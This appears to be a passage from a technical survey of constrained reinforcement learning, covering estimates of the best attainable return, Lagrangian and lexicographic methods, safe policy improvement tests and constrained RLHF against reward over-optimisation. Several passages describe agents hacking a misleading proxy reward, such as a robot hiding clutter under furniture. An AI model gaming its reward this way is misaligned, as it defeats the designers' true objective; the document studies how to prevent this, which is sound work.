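An algorithm that requires a policy to reach the best attainable true return, max J, needs an estimate of max J. EIPO and TGRL use the current return of a task-only policy, but that policy may be far from optimal. They also have to estimate the gap between that return and the main policy's. This estimate is noisy because the number of runs is limited, and it can be biased because they reuse runs that another policy collected.

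### Estimates that are too high or too low

The table shows how different estimates affect policies A (J = 10, H = 0), B (J = 10, H = 2) and C (J = 4, H = 9), with mixtures of B and C allowed.

| Estimate used as b | Optimal α | J | J + H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | None (α grows without limit) | 10 | 12 |
| 10 | Any value from 1/6 up | 10 | 12 |
| 9 | 1/6 | 9 | 12.17 |
| 7 | 1/6 | 7 | 12.5 |
| 4 | Any value from 0 to 1/6 | 4 | 13 |
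| 0 | 0 | 4 | 13 |

No policy can reach 11. Even B falls short by 1, so with η = 0.02 the multiplier grows by 0.02 at every update. After 5,000 updates, α is 100 and the proxy's relative weight is 1/101. B is still the best policy, but it has become hard to find because, with the reward (1 + α)r + h, it scores 1,012 and A scores 1,010. An error of 1 per cent in either score is larger than that difference.

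If the estimate is 10 − δ, with δ between 0 and 6, the agent can mix B and C, giving up δ of true return to raise J + H by only δ/6. With an estimate of 9, it gives up 1 unit of true return to gain 0.17 in the objective. With an estimate of 4, C satisfies the constraint by itself.

If the multiplier α keeps growing, the estimate b may be too high. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) uses this signal for constraints that apply in every state, and shows that the multiplier goes to infinity in states where no policy can satisfy the constraint. But α also grows steadily if b is correct and the agent is stuck at J = 8. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), which requires a minimum return for task success, notes that α can also become very large before the agent has learned the task. An estimate that is too low can't be detected this way, because the optimal α is 1/6 for every estimate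 between 4 and 10.

Some methods keep the multiplier between 0 and 1 by passing an unbounded variable through a sigmoid function, as in *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality* (2023). This stops the combined reward from growing without bound, but it doesn't make the constraint feasible. If the proxy reward is weighted by one minus the multiplier, its weight still goes to zero.

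A proportional tolerance gives better protection. If b is set to 90 per cent of the estimate, an estimate of 11 gives b = 9.9, which is still below B. The constraint becomes infeasible only if the estimate is above 11.1. But a correct estimate of 10 gives b = 9, and the policy loses one unit of true return.

### With an optimal reference, α can never fall

If the task-only policy π_J is optimal, no main policy π can beat it, so α never falls. Its total rise is η times the sum of π's shortfalls relative to π_J during training. If J climbs steadily from 0 to an optimal value of 10 over 1,000 updates, the shortfalls add up to about 5,000, and with η = 0.02, α rises by about 100. If the same climb takes 10,000 updates, α rises by about 1,000. The proxy therefore loses the most weight on tasks that are slow to learn, where the agent probably needs it most.

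α can fall only if the reference was not optimal or the estimated gap was wrong. Chen and colleagues credit part of EIPO's success to such falls, as in *Carnival*, but α would never fall under an exact version of their constraint.

TGRL benefits from the same imperfection. Shenfeld and colleagues tried several starting values of α on Lava Crossing, and all led to the same final performance. If the reference had been optimal and the gap exact, α could not have fallen from a starting value that was too high.

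An improving reference can still lead to the right policy. In the table below, α starts at 0.1, and the main policy immediately learns the best behavior for the current α.

| Reference return | Main policy | J(π) − J(π_J) | Effect on α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | +4 | Falls to 0 |
| 4 | C | 0 | Stays at 0 |
| 10 | C | −6 | Rises by 0.12 per update |
| 10 | B | 0 | Stays at 0.24 |

Once the reference reaches 10, two updates are enough to switch the agent from C to B. How long the main policy was ahead doesn't matter, because α can't go below zero. But if the reference stops improving at 4, the agent keeps C.

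### A slack constraint allows both exploration and hacking

In a task without negative rewards, b is zero and the constraint has no effect until the task-only policy finds some reward. This is useful if the proxy is a good exploration bonus, because the agent can travel far from its starting point without being penalized for earning nothing. However, an agent with a misleading proxy isn't penalized either. A robot that hides clutter under the furniture and one that is still learning to put things away may both have a true return of zero. The multiplier depends only on true returns, so it is updated the same way for both robots.

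Sharing data between the policies doesn't help at this stage, because neither has any successes to share. Shenfeld and colleagues note that a student that needs to move far from its teacher's behavior may have to get worse before it improves. Pure imitation is then a local optimum, and they suggest escaping it may require an additional exploration bonus.

Zheng and colleagues' method prolongs the free period because, for stability, it maximises J + H/max(α, 1), which keeps the proxy at full weight until α exceeds 1. If α starts at zero, with η = 0.02 and a constant shortfall of 1, it takes 50 updates to reach 1.

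### Noise and bias in the estimated gap

Even with an exact reference, noise can make the agent return to C. Suppose training has reached B, with b = 10, α = 0.24 and η = 0.02, and each measured gap has a standard deviation of 1. The true gap is zero, so α moves only because of noise. After 16 updates, its typical drift is 0.02 × √16 = 0.08. A downward drift of that size takes α below 1/6, where C becomes the best policy. The measured gap then drops to about −6, which pushes α back up. With η = 0.002, a drift of 0.08 takes about 1,600 updates, so the agent returns to C less often.

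Noise does more harm if the algorithm uses the highest return it has measured as its estimate of max J. If measurements of B's return have a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest of 100 will average about 11.25, which no policy can achieve.

Shenfeld and colleagues found they had to normalise the estimated gap to use one step size for all tasks. If normalising means dividing by the gap's recent spread, it can amplify noise. Once the two policies are equally good, the spread consists only of noise, so small random fluctuations move α as much as real differences did earlier.

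Bias, unlike noise, doesn't average out, and it has the same effect as changing b. In the two-lock door example, EIPO's clipped estimate gave a gap of 0.05 when the true gap was 0.75. An exact estimate would give 0.05 if the reference level were 0.95 instead of 0.25. Underestimating the gap can compensate for an undertrained reference, so each error may make the other harder to notice.

EIPO's estimate has a different problem when the reference policy is optimal. If the task-only policy always turns the key and the main policy always walks away, the true gap is −1. But EIPO estimates the gap from the task-only policy's runs, which contain only key turns. These have an advantage of zero under an optimal policy, so the estimate is zero and α doesn't change. In practice, PPO policies keep some randomness. If the task-only policy turned each key 99 per cent of the time, about one run in 50 would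 contain a mistake, and nearly the whole estimate would come from those few runs. HEPO avoids this problem because it also uses fresh runs from the main policy.

### Recording a level that the agent has reached

Skalse and colleagues' policy-based algorithm needs no second policy. It first optimises J and records the return that the agent reaches. It then optimises H while requiring J to stay within a small tolerance τ of the record. With J as the first reward and H as the second, each update has three steps:

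1. If J has not converged, set b to its current estimate.
2. Move the policy's parameters in the direction (β_J + αβ_H)∇J + β_H∇H.
3. Set α ← max(0, α + η( b − τ − J )).

The learning rates β_J, β_H and η shrink at different speeds. In the proof, the policy adapts fastest to J and more slowly to H, and the multiplier changes most slowly. After t updates, the rates could be t^−0.6, t^−0.8 and t^−0.9, with τ = 1/t. For each process, the proof can then treat the slower ones as fixed and the faster ones as converged. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), which introduced RCPO, also updates the multiplier more slowly than the policy, but the designer sets its limit in advance.

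These rates separate very slowly. After a million updates, β_H is still 6 per cent of β_J and η is 25 per cent of β_H, so a real training run remains far from the limit that the proof describes.

The proxy's relative weight in step 2 is 1/(β_J/β_H + α), which goes to zero even if α stays at zero. Even a weak push along ∇H can still move the policy among policies with equal J, because ∇J is zero at a maximum of J. The growing weight on J also helps in the earlier task with J = 10 − x² and H = 2 + x, where no finite multiplier was enough. With α = 0, the two weighted gradients balance at x ≈ 0.03 after a million updates, where J is 9.999.

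Apart from noise, the recorded level is feasible because the agent has already reached it, but it can be too low. If the optimisation of J stops at 4, the algorithm records 4 and C satisfies the constraint. With a sparse reward, J may stay at zero from the start and look as if it has converged.

### What the convergence proof covers

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an ordinary algorithm finds a local or global optimum for a single reward, the lexicographic version built on it finds a local or global lexicographic optimum, respectively. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that the policy is twice continuously differentiable in its parameters, that the value networks would converge if the policy were held fixed, and that all rewards use the same form of training objective. An error remains that depends on which policies and values the networks can represent.

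A weighted sum of J and H can have stationary points that are not optima even if J and H each have none. One step of the proof relies on this being impossible, so it needs repair. For example, 2x + sin x and −2x have no stationary points, but their sum, sin x, has one at the bottom of every trough. If J and H use the same discount factor, however, their weighted sum is the return for a single combined reward. The ordinary algorithm's guarantee then covers the sum directly, as long as it holds for every bounded reward.

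At a local lexicographic optimum, no small change to the parameters raises J, and none raises H without lowering J. Policy C could be a local optimum if every small change made it worse, even though its true return is 4. Of the three policies, only B is a global lexicographic optimum.

Skalse and colleagues prove only local convergence for their version of A2C, a basic policy-gradient method. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the value functions are linear in fixed features. They prove global convergence for their version of PPO, which uses a penalty instead of clipping. But this result is for two-layer networks, and the error disappears only as the layers become infinitely wide.

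Their value-based method learns separate Q-values for each reward. In every state, it keeps the actions whose Q-value for J is within τ of the best, then chooses the one with the highest Q-value for H. Small losses can add up over a run, so the guarantee allows a total loss in J of τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is 10, which is B's entire true return. Exact convergence requires τ to be smaller than the smallest difference between the Q-values of two actions (presumably counting only actions with different values), which nobody knows in advance. τ can instead shrink during training, but if it shrinks faster than the errors in the Q-values, the algorithm may discard one of two equally good actions.

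### Experiments with lexicographic algorithms

Skalse and colleagues tested their algorithms on three tasks in which the first priority was to minimise a safety cost and the second was to earn task reward. They ran each algorithm ten times per task. RCPO had to keep the cost below a limit of 10, 5 or 1, depending on the task.

| Task | Safety cost | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart that should stay in a safe area | Low for the lexicographic methods and RCPO | Value-based method highest, then RCPO, then lexicographic A2C and PPO |
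| Crossing a grid with unsafe squares | Lowest for the value-based method; about equal for lexicographic A2C and PPO and RCPO | Lexicographic A2C and PPO highest, RCPO low, value-based method none |
| Driving through a busy intersection | About the same as a random agent for every method | Lexicographic A2C and RCPO highest of the constrained methods |

The comparison is approximate, because RCPO allows any cost up to a set limit, while the lexicographic methods are designed to reduce it further. On the cart task, the policy-based lexicographic methods reduced the cost more aggressively and earned less reward.

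Skalse and colleagues describe the intersection result as a graceful failure, because the agents still improved on the second objective after failing at the first. That description is reasonable when the second objective is reaching a destination, but if the second objective were a flawed proxy, the same behaviour would be reward hacking.

They suggest that designers could use extra rewards to guide learning without sacrificing the main objective, but leave this for future work. The lexicographic approach has a convergence proof, but none of their experiments tests whether it helps an agent learn from a sparse true reward.

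### Thresholds and projections

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a fixed threshold, such as arriving within 30 minutes, from a slack, such as taking at most 20 per cent longer than the fastest route. A slack adapts to the best return, but the algorithm has to find that return. A fixed threshold avoids this if the designer knows a sensible value.

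Some earlier methods based on Q-learning apply the threshold in every state, and Tercan and Prabhu show that this can fail when the only true reward is at a goal. Suppose the reward at the goal is 1, γ is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.9. Three steps from the goal, the best action has a value of 0.81, so the agent treats the first objective as unmet and ignores the second. Without discounting, every action has a value of 1 because the agent can still reach the goal later, so it may never go there. A constraint on the return of the whole policy avoids this problem.

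Their own algorithm uses gradients to improve the first objective that is below its threshold. To avoid lowering the objectives already above their thresholds, it keeps the update at an angle of less than 90 degrees to each of their gradients. An update at exactly 90 degrees can still lower a return, because returns are curved. For example, if J = 10 − x² − y² and the agent is at x = 1, y = 0, J has no slope in the y direction, but a step of 0.1 in that direction lowers it from 9 to 8.99.

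In a maze where avoiding penalties came first, seven of ten runs produced policies with 90 per cent success. Only four did when reaching the goal came first, which is the case where the main reward is sparse.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, do without a recorded level and a tuned threshold. For two objectives, their method chooses the update d closest to ∇H that satisfies

∇J · d ≥ 0

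If ∇J = (1, 0) and ∇H = (−1, 1), the update is d = (0, 1). It keeps the part of the proxy's gradient that doesn't conflict with J, but it doesn't improve J. The method therefore chooses at random how many of the top priorities to include in each update, so with two objectives about half of the updates train J alone.

Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on a small map where an agent had to stay inside the boundary, avoid an obstacle and reach one or two goals, in that order of priority. After a million steps, and over ten random seeds, their method completed the tasks. Skalse and colleagues' version of PPO failed to avoid the obstacle. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to its sensitivity to the multiplier's settings, so better settings might have changed the result. Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm got stuck on the two-goal tasks, apparently because suitable thresholds were hard to choose.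 Without the random choice of priorities, Qiu and colleagues' method favoured the less important goal.

Their condition does not solve the sparse-reward problem. If the agent has found no true reward, its estimate of ∇J is zero, so every update satisfies the condition, including updates that hack the proxy.

### Learning the threshold from data

Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, study safety constraints with unknown thresholds, where the agent observes a noisy sample of the threshold at every step. Their algorithm, SPOT, averages the samples from a recent share of the episodes, such as the latest half. This window grows during training, so the estimate becomes more precise but can still follow changes in the threshold. A pessimistic version adds a margin for uncertainty to the threshold, and an optimistic version subtracts it. The total violation over T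 episodes grows roughly as √T, so running 100 times as many episodes reduces the average violation per episode to about a tenth.

SPOT can't be applied directly to max J, because no environment provides samples of max J. The returns of a task-only policy measure only how good that policy is. If they rise steadily from 0 to 10, the average over the latest half of training is 7.5, although the policy now earns 10. The pessimistic version would also be infeasible, because a correct estimate of the maximum plus a margin is a level no policy can reach. The optimistic version is feasible, but it lets the policy give up true return up to the size of the margin.

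Other methods infer the limit from people. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns the cost function and its limit together from preferences, by fixing the limit at zero and letting the learned cost include the offset. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) recovers a limit from a single expert demonstration. Its estimate was close to the true value on three of four simulated systems, but on the fourth, a four-legged robot, it was −2.05 when the true value was −3.0. Both methods recover a limit that people already know or respect, whereas perhaps nobody knows the best attainable return.

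A designer can also replace max J with a lower level. *DGPO* (2022), which trains varied policies, treats every policy above a fixed target return as optimal. *Dual-Force* (2025) sets the level to a fraction of an expert's return. That level is feasible if the agent can do what the expert did, but if a policy better than the expert's exists, the agent can meet the level and still get less true return than it could have.

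## Can improvement on the true objective be guaranteed from limited data?

Nobody knows the best attainable true return during training, but a designer usually knows which policy is in use now. Safe policy improvement compares a new policy π with this baseline, π₀, and requires

Pr( J(π) ≥ J(π₀) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where ζ is the loss that the designer will accept, possibly zero, and δ is the accepted chance of error, such as 5 per cent. The probability is over the data that the algorithm learns from. If the designer repeated the whole procedure with 100 new data sets, about five of them at most should produce a policy that is worse than allowed.

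### Small steps with a guaranteed gain

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, introduced conservative policy iteration in the same paper as the performance-difference lemma. The algorithm starts with a current policy π and finds a candidate π′ that usually chooses better actions. Instead of switching to π′, it mixes the two:

π_new(a|s) = (1 − p) π(a|s) + p π′(a|s)

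At each step, the agent follows π′ with probability p. Let Ā be the average advantage of the candidate's actions in the states that π visits, and let ε be the size of their largest average advantage, positive or negative, in any single state. Then

J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ p/(1 − γ) × [ Ā − 2pγε / (1 − γ(1 − p)) ]

The term with Ā is what the gain would be if the agent kept visiting the same states. The term with ε accounts for the possibility that the new actions lead to states where π′ chooses badly. The ε term shrinks faster than the gain as p gets smaller, so if Ā is positive, a small enough p always improves the policy.

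If we multiply returns by 1 − γ and call the largest reward R, then setting p = (1 − γ)Ā/4R guarantees a gain of at least Ā²/8R. Suppose there is only one state, the current policy earns 0 at every step, π′ would earn 1, and γ is 0.9. Then Ā is 0.1, p is 0.0025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. The actual gain is 0.0025, while switching completely to π′ would gain 1.

The algorithm must also estimate Ā accurately enough for every update to be correct. With rewards up to 1, four actions, a tolerance of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it may make up to 7,200 updates, and the paper's error bound implies about 1.4 million sampled runs before each update.

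These runs start from states drawn from a restart distribution, which the designer chooses to cover a range of states. The guaranteed improvement is in the return from those states, not from the task's own starting point. Kakade and Langford use restarts because an agent may rarely visit the states where it most needs to improve. In their example, each state in a chain of 50 has two actions that lead away from the goal and one that leads towards it. An agent that acts at random takes about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and until then its data don't show which actions help.

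*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) adapts the idea to function approximators such as neural networks. In classical control tasks, its variants kept their guaranteed lower bound and did at least as well as the standard algorithms.

### Testing one candidate on data set aside

On a grid of 16 squares, conservative policy iteration would have needed more than 1,400 runs to make a single change, according to Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. Their own method puts no limit on the size of the change and checks the result instead:

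1. Choose a required return b and an error rate δ. Put a fifth of the recorded runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search the training set for one candidate with a high predicted return that should also pass the test.
3. Use the test set to compute a lower bound on the candidate's J that is correct with probability 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if this bound is at least b. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", in which case the user can keep the baseline.

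The split matters because a search on the test data would find policies that passed by luck. Even with two policies to choose from, the chance of wrongly accepting one could be as high as 2δ, and a real search involves far more policies.

The recorded runs come from the baseline or other earlier policies, so step 3 uses importance sampling. It multiplies each run's return by the ratio of the candidate's probability of taking the recorded actions to the old policy's probability. In the example of the door with two locks, suppose the old policy turns the key half the time at each lock and the candidate always turns it. A quarter of the recorded runs open the door. Each of these has a weight of 1/0.5 × 1/0.5 = 4, and the others have a weight of 0, so the estimate averages 1, which is the candidate's true return.

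With ten locks, only one recorded run in 1,024 opens the door on average, and its weight is 1,024. A log of 500 runs has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no successes, in which case the estimate is zero. Better statistical methods can't always solve this problem. *The Certification Exponent* (2026) cites recent proofs that, when the old policy's choices depend on the history of the run, the number of episodes needed to evaluate a new policy can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

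Thomas and colleagues tried three ways of computing the lower bound. The most conservative caps the weighted returns, which can only lower their average, so the lower bound remains valid. The other two, a t-test and a bootstrap (which resamples the data), need fewer runs but rely on approximations. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the method found a better policy from 900 runs using the most conservative bound. Limiting how far the candidate could move from the baseline reduced this to 400. With the bootstrap, a repeated version of the method could improve the policy after as few as 50 runs. Fewer than 0.6 per cent of accepted policies on this task were worse than required; the allowed rate was 5 per cent.

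In these experiments, b was an estimate of the baseline's return, but the guarantee assumes that b is exact. A designer who estimates b from a small sample therefore has less protection than δ implies.

### Keeping the baseline where data are scarce

A test of this kind accepts or rejects the whole policy, even if the new policy is clearly better in some states and uncertain only in others. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, give an example in which both policies end up in the same uncertain state. Depending on how that state behaves, the baseline earns 10 or −10 and the new policy earns 11 or −9. Comparing the new policy's worst case, −9, with the baseline's best case, 10, would lead a designer to reject it, although it is better by 1 either way. They instead choose the policy with the largest worst-case difference:

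maximise over π the minimum over plausible models M of [ J_M(π) − J_M(π₀) ]

Solving this exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. The approximate version assumes that the data describe the baseline's actions perfectly.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) uses a simpler rule. If an action appears fewer than N times in a given state in the data, its algorithm, SPIBB, keeps the baseline's probability for that action. The remaining probability goes to whichever well-sampled action has the highest estimated value. Suppose the baseline takes three actions in a state with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the data contain 100, 60 and 3 examples of them. With N = 10, the third action keeps its 0.2, even if three lucky outcomes make it look the best. Whichever of the other two has the higher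 estimated value gets the remaining 0.8.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true return is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) × √( (2/N) log( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ) − predicted gain

V is the largest possible return, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and the predicted gain is the improvement calculated in a model built from the data.

The main experiment used a 5 × 5 grid in which moves sometimes go in the wrong direction and reaching the goal earns 1. The baseline's return was 0.4 and the best policy's was 0.6. Laroche and colleagues repeated the procedure 100,000 times with new data and examined the worst 1 per cent of results. Ordinary learning from the data improved the average but sometimes produced terrible policies, even with large data sets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the data contained only one or two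 examples of them. With N = 20, SPIBB was safe even in the worst 1 per cent, and with large data sets it came close to the best policy.

The theorem's guarantee is too weak to explain the rule's success in this experiment. With 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and N = 20, the first term of ζ is about 128, but no return in this task is above 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 33 million examples of every action in every state.

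The same gap persists in later work. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pool the counts for actions known to have the same outcome probabilities, as when the chance of slipping on ice is the same everywhere on a map. This reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in two of their test environments, a grid and a game of rock-paper-scissors. But they note that researchers usually choose N by hand because the theoretical value is too large. With N = 200, their bound for a simulated taxi task allows a loss of about 2,895.

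For larger problems, Laroche and colleagues replaced exact counts with a measure of how many similar states the data contain. On a simulated helicopter task, a standard deep Q-learning agent trained on recorded data did worse than the baseline. When N was at least 8, the SPIBB version improved both the average and the worst 10 per cent of results. *Deep SPI* (2025) extends the theory to learned world models, where the permitted loss depends on the model's prediction errors. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) extends it to several rewards at once, so a designer could in principle protect both J and H.

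None of these methods explores. If the baseline never takes an action, SPIBB has no data on it and leaves its probability at zero. A designer may need a proxy to find a better policy, and could then apply a test like the one by Thomas and colleagues to that policy. The test remains valid however the designer trained the policy, as long as the training didn't use the test data.

### How many episodes does a comparison take?

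Testing is easier when the designer can run both policies. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and each policy runs for n independent episodes. If the new policy is no better than the baseline, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its average return is higher by t or more:

Pr( observed difference ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−nt²)

For 95 per cent confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(20)/t². With t = 0.05, this is 2.996/0.0025, which rounds up to 1,199 episodes per policy. The table shows how this number changes with the requirements.

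| Requirement | Episodes per policy |
|---|---|
| Observed difference of 0.05, one planned test | 1,199 |
| Observed difference of 0.01, one planned test | 29,958 |
| Observed difference of 0.05, separate bounds for the two policies | 2,952 |
| True difference of 0.05, with at least a 95 per cent chance of passing | 4,794 |
| Observed difference of 0.05, allowing for 100 tests | 3,041 |

A test with 1,199 episodes may miss a real improvement of 0.05, because the observed difference will fall below 0.05 about half the time. A reliable test needs four times as many episodes. The row with separate bounds shows how many episodes are needed for the comparison that Petrik and colleagues criticise.

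Hoeffding's inequality assumes nothing about returns except their range, so it often requires more episodes than necessary. If returns have a standard deviation of 0.1, a test based on the normal distribution needs only about 22 episodes for an observed difference of 0.05. But the standard deviation has to be estimated, and the estimate can be badly wrong when success is rare. For example, it is zero if neither policy has succeeded yet.

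### Why repeated tests cost more

A designer would like to test each new version of the policy during training. If no version is better than the baseline and each test has a 5 per cent chance of error (δ = 0.05), ten independent tests will wrongly approve at least one version about 40 per cent of the time. For their repeated method, Thomas and colleagues originally limited the chance of a wrong approval to 2δ, regardless of the number of tests. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ for k tests, or 1 if that is smaller.

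To keep the total error at 5 per cent over 100 tests, the designer can allow each test an error of 0.05 per cent. This raises the requirement from 1,199 to 3,041 episodes per policy. Running separate episodes for each version increases the total even more, to 304,100 for 100 versions, plus the episodes for the baseline.

Checking the result after every episode and stopping once the new policy looks better increases false positives unless the test corrects for it (*AnyRank*, 2026). One correction is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability 1 − δ, all contain the true value, however often the designer checks. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compares robot policies using both confidence sequences and a test designed for comparisons. The test needed fewer trials on every task. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) gives a near-optimal stopping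 rule for a set maximum number of trials.

These tests can finish early when one policy is much better, but both policies must stay fixed during the test. A policy in training changes after every batch, so its earlier episodes no longer reflect its current behavior.

Every test needs more data to guarantee a smaller error rate δ. For recorded data, *The Certification Exponent* proves that a valid sequential test needs at least log(1/δ)/K* episodes on average, where K* depends on the policies and the environment. As in the Hoeffding example, dividing δ by 100 multiplies this minimum by about 2.5.

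### What a multiplier does not certify

In Lagrangian training, EIPO and HEPO use the estimated difference in J between two policies to adjust α. Each estimate moves α only a little, and later batches can correct a mistake, so a few noisy episodes may be enough. The decision to deploy a policy needs much stronger evidence because deploying a bad one is harder to undo.

The theory also guarantees less about individual policies, because a Lagrangian method often meets its constraint only on average over the policies it has produced. In the example with b = 7, a designer who stops training at the wrong moment gets policy C. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that physical systems often still need other safeguards during training and after deployment.

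A test of the final policy would easily detect this. If returns lie between 0 and 10, dividing by 10 gives policy B a return of 1 and makes the required level 0.7. Showing that B exceeds this known level takes only 17 episodes. Policies B and D have true returns of 10 and 9.9, and establishing an observed difference of 0.1 between them would take the 29,958 episodes in the table.

If b is set to the exact maximum, no policy can pass reliably, because even the best policy only equals b and a valid 95 per cent lower bound will reach b at most 5 per cent of the time. A designer who wants a certificate must therefore set b below the maximum by some tolerance, as strict feasibility also requires. The smaller the tolerance, the more episodes are needed.

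### Combining a multiplier with a test

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, do combine the two. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains a language model to be helpful while limiting its average harmfulness, as scored by a learned model. If J is the harmfulness score with its sign reversed, the constraint during training is

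Ĵ − KŜ ≥ b

where Ĵ and Ŝ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in a sample, and K is a safety margin that depends on δ and the amount of data. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this stricter constraint, which makes the trained model more likely to pass the final test. A t-test on prompts set aside earlier then decides whether to return the model or "No Solution Found".

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and an allowed failure rate of 10 per cent, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. A method that failed exactly 10 per cent of the time would have about a 4 per cent chance of doing that well. However, every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model. In another experiment with five increasingly strict harm limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while the ordinary Lagrangian method violated the two strictest, though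 each setting was run only once. The margin probably explains this difference, because the test only accepts or rejects models.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) is closer in form to the constraint J ≥ b. Its method maximises one learned reward while requiring minimum levels of others, with a multiplier for each requirement and confidence bounds to account for errors in the learned rewards. The paper also bounds how far the trained policy can fall short of each minimum. Strong duality holds if some policy exceeds all the minimums at once.

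*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) combines the other two ideas without a multiplier. It uses the baseline wherever the data don't clearly favour one of two actions, then tests the resulting policy on separate data. The error rate stayed at or below 5 per cent over more than 2,000 repetitions with synthetic data.

No published version of EIPO, TGRL or HEPO appears to include a held-out test against a baseline. Adding one would be simple. After training, the policy would be frozen and run alongside the baseline on new episodes, and the baseline would be kept unless the new policy passed. The extra episodes would take little time in a fast simulator, but on a real robot with one-minute episodes, running 1,199 for each of the two policies would take about 40 hours in total.

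## Can the constraint be used for language models, whose true objective is costly to measure?

In most of the experiments described so far, a simulator or a game computes the true reward at almost no cost. But a company that trains a chatbot wants helpful and honest answers, which people have to judge. Wang and colleagues note that human preferences are noisy and expensive to collect. The constraint J(π) ≥ b makes equal sense for a chatbot, but few developers can afford the measurements it requires.

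### Where the Lagrangian needs the true reward

A Lagrangian method uses the true reward in two places. One is the multiplier update, which requires only a rough estimate of the average true reward, J. If J is the share of the policy's answers that people prefer to a baseline's, 625 comparisons estimate it with a standard error of at most 2 percentage points.

The policy update needs far more measurements of r, because the combined reward, (1 + α)r + h, includes r for every response the algorithm trains on. Raising α has no effect on a response whose r is missing. A run with 1,000 updates of 512 responses each would take 512,000 human judgements, or more than 8,500 hours of work at a minute per response.

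Most studies of reward over-optimization use a gold reward model, a stronger evaluator that stands in for human judgement, because human evaluation costs so much (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*). But a gold model is itself a proxy, so if a developer used one as r, a rising α would increase the pressure on the policy to exploit the gold model's mistakes.

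EIPO, TGRL and HEPO also need memory for a second policy. Ordinary mixed-precision training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a second model with seven billion parameters would need another 112 GB, before counting the memory used to process text. The developer can avoid this by using a fixed reference, measuring the initial model's true return once and setting b to that value.

Many developers already use something like a multiplier, but for a different constraint. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a language model on a learned reward model and subtract a penalty for moving away from the initial model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to the same text. A common rule raises the penalty's coefficient when the divergence exceeds a target and lowers it otherwise. This doesn't require measuring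 the true reward, but limiting how far the model moves doesn't limit how much worse it may do on the true objective.

### Stopping each proxy at its most useful level

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, put the constraint on the proxy instead of on J. They call the proxy score at which the gold evaluation peaks the proxy point, θ. Once they know θ for each of two proxies, they solve

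minimise the divergence from the initial model, subject to H₁(π) = θ₁ and H₂(π) = θ₂

Because these constraints are equalities, a multiplier turns negative if its proxy score stays above θ for long enough, and the policy is then trained to lower that score.

Moskovitz and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One proxy, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched the words of the real reply. The other measured whether the line had the same intent as the real reply, such as asking a question. The gold evaluation averaged six automatic measures of word overlap and variety. They chose these measures because over-optimising either proxy lowered them, and they say the score doesn't model human preferences.

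To find the proxy points, they trained models on one proxy at a time and recorded both proxy scores and the gold score during training. They then fitted a surface that predicts the gold score from the two proxy scores and took its highest point, which was at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. These values differed from the peaks found for each proxy separately, because the proxies are correlated, and they worked better as targets.

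| Method | What it maximises | Requirement on each proxy | Gold evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Closeness to the initial model | Equal to θ | Best at the end of training |
| Lower limit | Closeness to the initial model | At least θ | Slightly lower |
| Upper limit | Weighted sum of the proxies | At most θ | Lower, with unstable training |
| Squared penalty | Nothing else | Near θ, with fixed weights | Lower |
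| Ordinary PPO | Weighted sum of the proxies | None | Lower |

With the lower limit, the intent score drifted above its proxy point, which may explain the slightly worse result. The equality version was also more robust than ordinary PPO when training lasted three times as long. But the targets have to be accurate, since setting them 10 per cent too high or too low reduced the gold score.

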